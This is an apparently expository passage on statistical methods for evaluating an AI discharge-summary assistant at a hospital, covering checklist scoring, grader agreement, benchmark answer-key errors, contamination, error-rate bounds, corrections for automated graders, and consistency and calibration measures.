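The benchmark's scoring method, CLEAR, turns the expert's document and the output under test into checklists before comparing them. For each rubric item, one language model extracts the relevant information from the expert's document, or enters "N/A" if there is none, and a second model does the same with the output. An automated grader, which is also a language model, then compares the two entries in both directions. For example, if the item is the patient's blood-thinning medicine, the expert's entry might read "apixaban 5 mg twice a day".

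| Entry from the draft | Does the expert's entry cover it? (precision) | Does it cover the expert's entry? (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Apixaban | Yes | No |
| Apixaban 5 mg twice a day, and aspirin | No | Yes |
| Apixaban 5 mg twice a day | Yes | Yes |
| Apixaban 2.5 mg twice a day | No | No |

Checklist precision is the share of items with a "yes" in the first direction and checklist recall the share with a "yes" in the second. Accuracy counts only the items with both. The first row shows an advantage over ordinary factual precision, because a vague entry loses recall even though it contains nothing false. To summarise precision $P$ and recall $R$ in one number, CLEAR uses their harmonic mean, known as F1:

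$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Comparing the content matters a great deal. Ruan and colleagues found that models from early 2025 could produce something under more than 67% of the required headings, but the best model's F1 was only 26.8%. A grader who checked only whether a summary had a medicines list, an allergy section and a follow-up plan would have rated the summaries far too highly.

The evidence that CLEAR itself grades correctly is weaker. Ruan and colleagues compared the verdicts of two automated graders, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on four tasks. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.81 and 0.89. Close agreement between two models does not establish that a lawyer or a doctor would agree with either of them. They also checked the extracted checklists on two tasks, including clinical notes, and found them more than 90% faithful and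 complete. That may be good enough for ranking models whose scores are far apart, but for a limit of 1 draft in 200, a clinician would have to confirm the extracted reference.

### When competent experts differ

Before HLE's release, its organisers twice drew a sample of 200 questions and had students from leading US universities solve them in full. They revised the set after the first round and estimated from the second that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. The figure was about 18% on a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed. FutureHouse, a research organisation, had claimed that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong, and the organisers attribute much of the gap to its reliance on one reviewer per question. They add that HealthBench's developers also found that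 physicians often disagreed on complex health topics.

So a published rate of disagreement depends partly on the rule for counting it. It also depends on how common errors are. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each of them reports an error:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

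Suppose two clinicians read the same 2,000 drafts and each marks ten as containing a severe error, but no draft is on both lists. They agree on 1,980 drafts, or 99%, but on none of the errors, and their kappa is approximately zero. If five drafts are on both lists, raw agreement rises only to 99.5%, while kappa rises to about 0.5. For rare errors, the hospital should report kappa or, more simply, how many of the drafts marked by one clinician were also marked by the other.

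When graders disagree, they should find out why before voting. Sometimes one of them knows something the others don't. HLE's reviewers had cases in which one person found a decades-old paper that settled the answer, and a majority vote would have overruled them. Other disagreements come from a vague rule, which can be made more specific. For example, the hospital can decide that "recovered" requires a note that no symptoms remain, then regrade the earlier drafts.

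Some differences will remain after both remedies. For example, two good doctors may disagree about whether a patient's summary should mention a harmless cyst found by chance on a scan. The reference should then accept either choice, since an assistant cannot be at fault for agreeing with one competent doctor over another. Presenting a disputed diagnosis as settled should still count as an error.

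Judging severity needs a stricter rule, because a draft wrongly graded "acceptable" can hurt someone. Suppose three clinicians grade a pilot sample of 200 drafts. One draft contains a severe error according to all three clinicians, two drafts do according to at least two, and five drafts do according to at least one. The rate of severe errors is therefore 0.5%, 1% or 2.5%, depending on how many clinicians must agree, and only the first meets the hospital's limit of 0.5%. Reporting all three rates shows decision-makers how much the result depends on the clinicians' disagreement. The hospital should choose which rate counts before the main test begins, or it will be tempted to choose the one that passes. A majority vote after discussion is a reasonable default, with a senior clinician reviewing every draft that any grader considers dangerous.

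### Errors in the answer key

Experts can also agree on a wrong answer, or a slip in preparing the test can corrupt a correct one. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, examined 15 older benchmarks on which leading models already scored highly. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the official answer. They corrected official answers that were wrong and removed questions that were contradictory or ambiguous. One arithmetic question mentioned 14 bags of cookies and asked how many bags there were, but the official answer was 2.

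Thirty of the 300 questions sampled from SVAMP were faulty. This is the set of school arithmetic problems that contained the cookie question. Models averaged 18.8 errors on the original sample and 4.3 on the cleaned one, so faulty questions accounted for about three quarters of the apparent errors. In GSM8K, another set of school problems, 27 of 300 questions (9%) were faulty, although the paper's introduction gives 5%. Vendrow and colleagues removed 86 of 250 questions from the worst reading-comprehension set. Almost every model still made mistakes on almost every cleaned set, and before the cleaning these mistakes had been easy to dismiss as noise in the test.

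Tests of AI agents also contain errors. In the airline part of τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows the airline's written policy and changes bookings in a database. A 2025 audit by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks, according to Rabanser and colleagues, who used only the other 26. The agents' stated confidence matched their results better on those 26 than on the full set. An agent that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

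A second audit found nearly the same number of faulty tasks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, identified 25 before they learned of the first audit. In nine tasks the expected actions conflicted with the airline's policy, in eight the instructions were ambiguous, and in eight the database or the grading program was at fault. Removing these tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

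The two audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks (kappa = 0.64), with both rejecting 20 and both accepting 21. They disagreed on the other nine, so "the 26 correct tasks" is one team's judgement. Kirgis and colleagues also had two language models look for faulty tasks. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 but also flagged 12 others, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and flagged nine others. Models can produce a useful list of tasks for people to examine, but they reject too many sound tasks to replace human review.

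These searches share a bias because they start from answers that the test marked as failures. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that they would miss a bad question if every model agreed with the key. Finding errors that inflate a system's score requires a different search. *Veritas* (2026), a study of programs that check agents' work, examined τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 24 airline tasks, the correct solution leaves the database unchanged, so the check cannot distinguish an agent that handled the request properly from one that did nothing. The hospital could make the same mistake with patients who have no allergies. If the reference leaves the allergy field empty, a draft written without considering allergies will pass, so the reference should require the words "no known allergies".

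Even a small share of faulty references can produce more false alarms than there are real errors. If the assistant makes severe errors at exactly the permitted rate, five of 1,000 drafts will contain one. If the reference wrongly lists an allergy for one patient in 100, it will add ten false alarms, and the assistant will appear to fail three times as often as it does. Clinicians can easily recheck these 15 suspected errors against the records. They should also recheck a random sample of drafts that passed, because a draft that repeats an error in the reference raises no alarm. Statistical methods can then correct the estimated error rate for the mistakes that remain.

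### Test items in the training data

A correct answer key loses its value if the model was trained on it. Developers train models on vast amounts of web text, and public test questions circulate on the web with their answers. A model can then score well by recalling an answer it could not have worked out. Researchers call this *contamination*, and one way to look for it is to reword a question while keeping the answer the same.

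Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested six models on 100 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of each question and a version that described the key people or things indirectly instead of naming them. The models averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. The drop from the original to the indirect versions was 7.0 percentage points overall and 19.8 points in both law and ethics. For 13.8% of a separate sample of 513 MMLU questions, a web search found much of the wording together with the correct answer.

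The drop in accuracy fits memorisation, but its size is doubtful. The paper's breakdown by subject gives an average drop of 11.5 points for what should be the same comparison. Each subject had only about 17 questions, so a drop of 19.8 points amounts to three or four questions per model. GPT-4o's own score rose by 8.9 points on the paraphrases it had written and by 0.6 on the indirect versions. Rewriting may also have made some questions harder or changed their correct answers. A better test would apply the same rewriting to new, unpublished questions. If accuracy fell as far on those, memorisation could not be the cause.

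Keeping some questions secret is a more direct defence. Humanity's Last Exam holds back a private set to check whether models do better on the published questions than on unseen ones. Its results also separate models released after publication, whose developers had access to the questions.

The hospital has an advantage here because its patient records should never have been on the web. But it can still contaminate its own test if staff adjust the assistant's prompt until it handles the test cases well, because the score will then no longer predict how the assistant handles other patients. With 2,000 discharges a month, the hospital can use one set of cases to improve the prompt and run every formal test on a fresh sample of patients discharged after the last change. Its contract should also bar the supplier from training on records sent to the model.

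## Estimating the error rate and how uncertain it is

The hospital's decision depends on how often the assistant will make severe errors on future patients, which the hospital can only estimate by counting such errors in a sample of drafts. An assistant that makes a severe error in 1 draft in 100 still has a better than one in three chance of producing 100 drafts in a row without one. Finding no severe errors in 100 drafts is therefore poor evidence that the assistant meets a limit of 1 in 200.

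### How many error-free drafts are enough

Suppose every draft has the same probability $\theta$ of containing a severe error, regardless of what happens in the others. The probability that $n$ drafts contain none is $(1-\theta)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $\theta$ at which this probability falls to 5%, because any higher rate would have made a clean test even less likely:

$$(1-\theta)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

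The approximation works because $\ln(1-\theta)$ is very close to $-\theta$ when $\theta$ is small, and $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. If the sample contains errors, a larger number replaces the 3.

| Severe errors found | Upper limit | Drafts needed to show 1 in 200 | Drafts needed to show 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 / n | 600 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 / n | 950 | 4,750 |
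| 2 | 6.30 / n | 1,260 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.75 / n | 1,550 | 7,750 |

Three errors in 600 drafts is an observed rate of exactly 1 in 200, but the upper limit is 1.3%, or about 1 in 77. The right-hand column applies if reviewers catch only half of severe omissions, because the hospital could then tolerate a severe omission in only 1 draft in 1,000. The 3,000 drafts needed for that stricter limit amount to six weeks of discharges. Only 100 patients a month have scanned paper records, so for them even the 600 drafts needed for the looser limit would take six months to collect.

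A good assistant can easily fail a test that allows no errors. With a true rate of 1 in 1,000, a fifth of the limit, it has a 55% chance of completing 600 drafts without a severe error. If the hospital instead grades 1,550 drafts and allows up to three errors, the same assistant passes 93% of the time, while an assistant at the limit still passes 5% of the time.

The hospital must choose the number of drafts and the number of allowed errors before it starts. If it plans to grade 600 drafts but finds one error and continues to 950, an assistant exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to about 7.5%.

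The error bars in most published evaluations use a different formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. For answers that are either right or wrong, with an average score $\bar{s}$, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. This works well for a model that gets 70% of 1,000 questions right, but poorly for rare errors. With no errors in 600 drafts the standard error is zero, as if the hospital knew the rate exactly. With three errors the interval runs from −0.06% to 1.06%, and a negative error rate is impossible. The rule of three comes from the exact method, named after Clopper and Pearson, which Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, also suggest for rare failures.

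### Why 3,000 claims are not 3,000 cases

The rule of three assumes that claims are independent, but those in one summary share a patient, a record and a single run of the model. If summaries for 100 patients contain about 3,000 claims and all of them are correct, the rule therefore doesn't justify an upper limit of 1 false claim in 1,000.

The cost of this dependence is easy to calculate. Let each of a summary's $m$ claims have a score $x$ (1 if false, 0 if not) with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two claims in the same summary. The variance of the summary's average score is

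$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{1}{m^2}\left[m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right]$$

If the claims were independent, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$, so the last bracket, called the *design effect*, is the factor by which dependence increases it. With 30 claims and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1, or 3.9, so 3,000 claims carry as much information as about 770 independent ones. The limit on the rate of false claims is then roughly 1 in 260 instead of 1 in 1,000. If the correlation were 1, the 3,000 claims would carry only as much information as 100 independent ones.

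The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. Miller's clustered standard error avoids having to assume one by using the scores themselves. For each cluster $c$, it adds up the amounts by which the scores lie above or below the overall average, which gives a total $D_c$:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}$$

If scores in the same cluster tend to be high or low together, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. Miller computed the standard error with and without accounting for clustering for Anthropic models on three public tests.

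| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered standard error ÷ ordinary one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (several questions on each passage) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (each maths problem in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (several questions on each passage) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 |

The design effect is the square of the value in the last column, about 3.5 for MGSM. With ten versions of each problem, that implies a correlation of about 0.28 between answers to versions of the same problem, and the 2,500 answers give about as much information as 700 independent ones. The effect varies between the three tests, so it is better to measure it than to guess it.

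Many published results still have error bars that are too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) now computes clustered standard errors, so there is little reason to omit them.

The hospital can avoid most of the problem by counting summaries and using one draft per patient. Ten drafts for each of 60 patients are not 600 independent cases, though they are useful for testing consistency. Summaries can also resemble each other, for instance when they come from the same ward. If the sample has 30 patients from each of 20 wards and the correlation within a ward is only 0.01, the design effect is 1.29, and the hospital needs about 775 error-free drafts instead of 600.

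Dependence makes a comparison of two assistants more precise when both draft summaries for the same patients. Suppose that out of 2,000 drafts each, assistant A has 20 with a serious fault and assistant B has 30. Treating these as separate samples gives a difference of 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 1.2, so B might be no worse than A. But suppose both assistants' drafts were faulty for 15 of the same patients, which leaves 5 patients for whom only A's draft was faulty and 15 for whom only B's was. Miller's paired formula uses the difference for each patient, which narrows the interval to between 0.06 and 0.94 points. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired and clustered formulas to more than two models.

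### Correcting an automated grader's count

Clinicians' time limits all these tests, so many evaluators use an automated grader, which can read every draft cheaply but makes mistakes. Its *sensitivity* is the share of flawed drafts that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of sound drafts that it passes. If $\theta$ is the true share of flawed drafts, the share $f$ that the grader flags combines correct flags and false alarms:

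$$f = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

$$\theta = \frac{f + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose the hospital's grader looks for moderate and severe errors and flags 6% of drafts, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. The true rate is then 0.03 divided by 0.77, or 3.9%. Out of 2,000 drafts, about 78 are flawed. The grader catches 62 of these and misses 16. It also flags 58 drafts wrongly, which brings the total flagged to 120.

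The sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from drafts that clinicians have also graded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty. With $n$ drafts that only the grader has read, and $m_1$ flawed and $m_0$ sound drafts that clinicians have also graded, the variance of the corrected estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

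where $q_1$ is the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. In their simulations, intervals around the grader's raw score almost never contained the true value, while intervals based on this correction contained it about 95% of the time, as they should.

*Prediction-powered inference* reaches an estimate without modelling the grader's two error rates. It starts from the share that the grader flags in the large set and subtracts the average amount by which the grader overstated the problem in the clinicians' set. A tuned version starts from the clinicians' own error rate $\bar{y}$ and adjusts it by a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference between the grader's flag rates in the two sets:

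$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{y} + \lambda\left(f_{\text{large set}} - f_{\text{clinicians' set}}\right)$$

The worse the grader, the smaller the best value of $\lambda$, so a useless grader has almost no influence on the result.

The choice of method makes a large difference. Suppose the grader reads 2,000 drafts, and clinicians and the grader both read another 500 chosen at random, of which about 20 are flawed. Standard variance formulas then give these margins:

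| Method | Estimate | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's raw count | 6.0% | ± 1.0 |
| Corrected, treating sensitivity and specificity as exact | 3.9% | ± 1.4 |
| Corrected, with their uncertainty included | 3.9% | ± 2.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.9% | ± 2.0 |
| The clinicians' 500 drafts alone | 3.9% | ± 1.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 3.9% | ± 1.4 |

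The raw count has the narrowest margin, but its interval excludes the right answer. The properly computed correction has a wider margin than the clinicians' 500 grades alone, so the hospital would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the grader than by correcting it this way. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in practice when they tested seven automated graders on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat human grades alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

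*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for large samples prediction-powered inference always has smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the correction because it still works when errors are more common in the human-graded set than in the large one. That would happen if the hospital's clinicians had graded mostly difficult cases. In a simulation where the true accuracy was 50% in the large set but ranged from 25% to 75% in the human-graded set, prediction-powered inference was biased and the correction was not.

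This defence assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. They may not be, since a record that confuses the assistant may also confuse the grader. If the hospital can draw the clinicians' drafts at random, the tuned method is better because it loses little when the grader is poor.

Reusing one set of sensitivity and specificity figures for two models is riskier. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the grader. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the grader's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those scores with the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the correction magnified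 the resulting bias. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with separate human grades for each model, put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 14 points.

Fiedler recommends publishing the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and weakening the conclusion if either is low or differs between models. To follow this advice, the hospital would need to measure both again whenever the supplier updates the assistant.

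Automated grading is least useful for severe errors, where the hospital needs it most. Feng and colleagues turn the correction into a pass-or-fail test by converting the tolerable error rate into a tolerable flag rate. If the grader is equally accurate on severe errors, an assistant that makes a severe error in 1 of every 200 drafts would have 3.385% of its drafts flagged, while a perfect assistant would have 3% flagged. The decision therefore depends on a difference of less than 0.4 percentage points.

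To avoid passing a bad system, the test also subtracts a margin for uncertainty. With the earlier samples of 2,000 and 500 drafts, the assistant would pass only if the grader flagged fewer than about 2% of drafts, and even a perfect assistant would usually fail. Clinicians would have to grade more than 5,000 sound drafts to measure the grader's specificity well enough for a perfect assistant to have an even chance of passing, whereas grading drafts directly would require only 600.

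The method works better at higher error rates. In a simulation with a tolerance of 25%, Feng and colleagues found that combining 10,000 automated grades with 100 human grades could work better than using the human grades alone, if the automated grader was good. The hospital could use its grader to monitor moderate errors and to find severe ones for repair, but rely on its clinicians for proof about severe errors.

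### What testing cannot prove

Showing that a system meets a limit of 1 error in 100,000 drafts would require 300,000 error-free drafts, or twelve and a half years of the hospital's discharges. Aviation's limit of one failure per billion flight hours would require three billion hours without a failure, which would take one machine about 340,000 years and a thousand machines running side by side about 340 years.

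Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that no statistical method can establish the very low failure rates required of life-critical software, because it would need an impractical amount of testing. They also reject two shortcuts. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the falling failure rate as engineers remove faults, but they still require too much testing. The other shortcut is to have separate teams write versions of the same program, so that a fault in one version does not bring down the system. The benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and no experiment can justify that assumption at such low failure rates.

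*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion after considering more kinds of evidence, including models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. Combining all this evidence lets engineers justify a higher level of reliability, but not as high as the most critical systems require.

A short calculation shows why a clean record supports only a limited claim about the future. Suppose someone begins with no opinion about $\theta$ and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $n$ error-free drafts, the probability that the next $n$ are also error-free is

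$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^{2n}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^{n}\,d\theta} = \frac{n+1}{2n+1} \approx \frac{1}{2}$$

So 600 error-free drafts give only even odds that the next 600 will also be error-free. They are good evidence that the error rate is below 1 in 200, but almost no evidence that it is below 1 in 100,000.

Despite these arguments, the hospital can still test against its own error limits, because they are less strict than aviation's. But if it doesn't count earlier results as evidence, it has to grade another 600 drafts after every update.

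One reply is that testers usually start with some opinion of the error rate. If the hospital judges that its test of the previous version should count as 300 error-free drafts of the new one, it needs only 300 more. That judgment is reasonable after a small change to the prompt but hard to defend after the supplier replaces the model. Earlier evidence also can't make a small test sufficient to support a claim of a very low error rate. To show a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 with 600 new drafts, the hospital would need earlier evidence equivalent to 299,400 error-free drafts, so the new test would contribute almost nothing.

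Concentrating on rare, dangerous cases can save far more work. Pan and colleagues adapt accelerated testing, in which engineers deliberately provoke failures, to AI systems using methods such as altering queries and injecting errors. Suppose one patient in ten has an allergy, and the hospital wants to show that at most 1 draft in 1,000 omits an allergy. Only those patients' drafts can contain this error, so the hospital needs to show a rate of at most 1 in 100 among them. That takes 300 error-free drafts instead of 3,000. The saving applies only to failures that someone has thought of and whose circumstances the hospital can identify.

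Safeguards in series are another way to get around the limit, because each part has to meet only a modest target. Suppose the hospital wants at most 1 released summary in 10,000 to have a severe allergy error. Testing this directly would take 30,000 error-free summaries. But if at most 1 draft in 200 contains such an error, the reviewers and the program that compares allergies with the record can together miss up to 1 in 50 of these errors and still meet the target.

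Butler and Finelli's objection applies here if the hospital measures the two checks separately and multiplies their miss rates. The hospital can avoid assuming independence by planting allergy errors in drafts and sending them through both checks together. If the checks catch all of 150 planted errors, the rule of three limits their combined miss rate to 1 in 50. If 600 drafts contain no allergy errors, the same rule limits the rate of drafts with such errors to 1 in 200. Multiplying the two limits gives the 1 in 10,000 with at least 90% confidence, because each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong.

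This approach would not work for a target of one failure in a billion, because even the individual parts would need impossibly long tests. At the hospital's scale, its main weakness is that the planted errors may be easier to spot than the assistant's own, which would make the checks look better than they are. The hospital should therefore copy the planted errors from mistakes that clinicians found in real drafts.

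## Testing whether answers repeat, survive rewording and come with usable confidence

Grading one draft for each of 600 patients gives the hospital an error rate, but it doesn't show whether a second draft for the same patient would contain the same error, whether a differently worded record would have caused one, or whether the assistant could have warned anyone. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and propose twelve measures that address these questions, each running from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The hospital's severity limits already address safety, which concerns how often and how badly failures cause harm, but the other three dimensions need their own tests.

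### Repeating the same request

To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs each task several times, records the share of runs that succeed, $\hat{p}$, and gives the task a score:

$$\text{score} = (2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of the score $(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the fraction of runs in which the agent succeeds. A task with 4 successes in 5 runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Three successes give 0.04, and either five or none gives 1. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$, which peaks at 0.25 when success and failure are equally common. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the score.

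Two agents with 80% accuracy can therefore get very different scores. An agent that always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks scores 1, while one that succeeds in four of five runs on every task scores 0.36. That is the minimum at 80% accuracy, and the minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.98 at 99.5%. If at most 1 draft in 200 contains a severe error, the hospital's score will be at least 0.98 whatever the pattern of errors, so the hospital will learn very little from it.

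For each draft with a severe error, the hospital would learn more by having the assistant write ten new drafts from the same record. If the penicillin allergy is missing from all ten, the cause probably lies in the record, the prompt or the model's handling of them, and someone can look for it. If it is missing from only one, the error is mostly due to chance. Comparing two drafts for the same patient could reveal a chance error, but would miss an error that recurs in both.

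A related measure, *pass^k*, comes from *τ-bench* (2024), which introduced the simulated airline tasks. It is the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 and the attempts are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The older measure *pass@k* is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which here is 0.99999. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run automatic tests on five solutions and keep one that works, but the hospital has no automatic test for finding the correct summary. *APEX-Agents* (2026) reports both measures for eight runs on each of 480 tasks, using pass@8 as a rough ceiling on what an agent can do and pass^8 as a measure of consistency.

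The figure of 0.59 applies when every task has the same 90% chance of success. If the agent always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, pass^5 is still 0.9. The fall from pass^1 to pass^k shows how much of an agent's success is luck. On *IDA-Bench* (2025), a test of data analysis, DeepSeek-V3 dropped from 25% on pass^1 to 5% on pass^3. Luck played a large part, because 5% is much closer to the 1.6% expected from a one-in-four chance on every task than to the 25% expected if the model solved the same quarter of the tasks every time.

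Published pass^k values also depend on the estimator. For $c$ successes in $n$ runs, *τ-bench* uses $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain only successes. Four successes in five runs give 0.6 for two attempts and 0 for five. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which covers 507 business tasks with 20 runs each, instead raises the observed success rate to the power $k$, which would give 0.64 and 0.33 in the same example. This method overstates pass^k on average, though less so with more runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises the many papers that do not measure repetition and report only the success rate of a single attempt, too often from a single run.

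### Why the same input can give different output

Most models have a *temperature* setting that controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At zero it always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same text. In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers, and rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that rounds to three digits after each addition gets 100 if it starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, but 101 if it adds the two 0.4s together first.

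Companies that host models process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which numbers are added, which slightly changes the results. If "5 mg" and "2.5 mg" are almost equally likely, that small change can decide which one appears in the draft. The rest of the draft is then generated based on that dose.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes an analysis in which the company Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation in answers mainly to batch size, which changes with the load on the server. The company rejects the more common explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, because the calculation usually contains no step that depends on that order. It has published code to address the problem. A hospital that ran its own model could therefore try to make its drafts repeatable, but a customer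 of a shared service cannot control how many other people are using it.

Repeatable drafts would make faults easier to reproduce and repair, but they would not be more accurate. For example, an assistant that writes "apixaban 2.5 mg" in all five drafts for a patient who takes 5 mg has perfect outcome consistency.

### Changing the wording

To measure prompt robustness, Rabanser and colleagues compare an agent's accuracy on the original instructions, $\text{Acc}_0$, with its accuracy on paraphrases that mean the same:

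$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right)$$

An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 72% when its tasks are reworded scores 0.9. Two similar ratios measure its robustness to tool failures and to changes in data format. Because each ratio compares averages, gains on some tasks can offset losses on others. For example, an agent that fails ten more tasks after rewording still gets a perfect score of 1 if it also passes ten that it previously failed.

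The hospital gives the assistant the same instructions for every patient, so the wording varies mostly in the records. One doctor writes "apixaban 5 mg twice daily" and another writes "apix 5 BD" for the same dose. The hospital could rewrite 100 test records in other doctors' styles, change the date format and the order of the notes, and have clinicians check that the meaning is unchanged. It should then count the patients whose drafts gained or lost a serious error after the rewording, because gains and losses could cancel out in the average error rate.

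### Confidence that a reviewer can use

*Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of being right. To measure it, a tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and compares each bin's average confidence $\bar{c}_b$ with its accuracy $\bar{y}_b$. Each bin $b$ counts in proportion to the number of answers in it, $n_b$ out of $N$:

$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\rvert$$

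*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and calculating the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

The *Brier score* reflects both qualities. It uses the squared gap between the confidence $c$ in an answer and the result $y$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, averaged over all the answers:

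$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1 - \text{average of } (c - y)^2$$

The differences matter for the version of the hospital's assistant whose 100 flawed drafts a month occur at random. Here are two hypothetical ways it could report its confidence.

| | Same confidence for every draft | Confidence that varies |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 95% for all 2,000 drafts | 99% for 1,800 drafts, 59% for 200 |
| Flawed drafts | 100 | 18 of the 1,800, 82 of the 200 |
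| Calibration | 1 | 1 |
| Discrimination | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Brier score | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Flawed drafts among the 200 least confident | About 10, if staff pick 200 at random | 82 |

Both versions are perfectly calibrated and their Brier scores are almost equal, but only the second helps reviewers decide where to look for errors. When a system is usually right, the easy cases dominate the Brier score, so the hospital should report discrimination separately. Discrimination is hard to measure for severe errors because, at the permitted rate, even 600 drafts contain only about three such errors.

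### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks left after an audit removed faulty ones. Each agent attempted every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. The team also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In separate runs, they changed data formats and gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

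Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all models. The agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run but carried them out in a different order. Most recovered well from faulty tools and changed formats. Their sensitivity to paraphrases varied widely, with pronounced drops for several models on GAIA.

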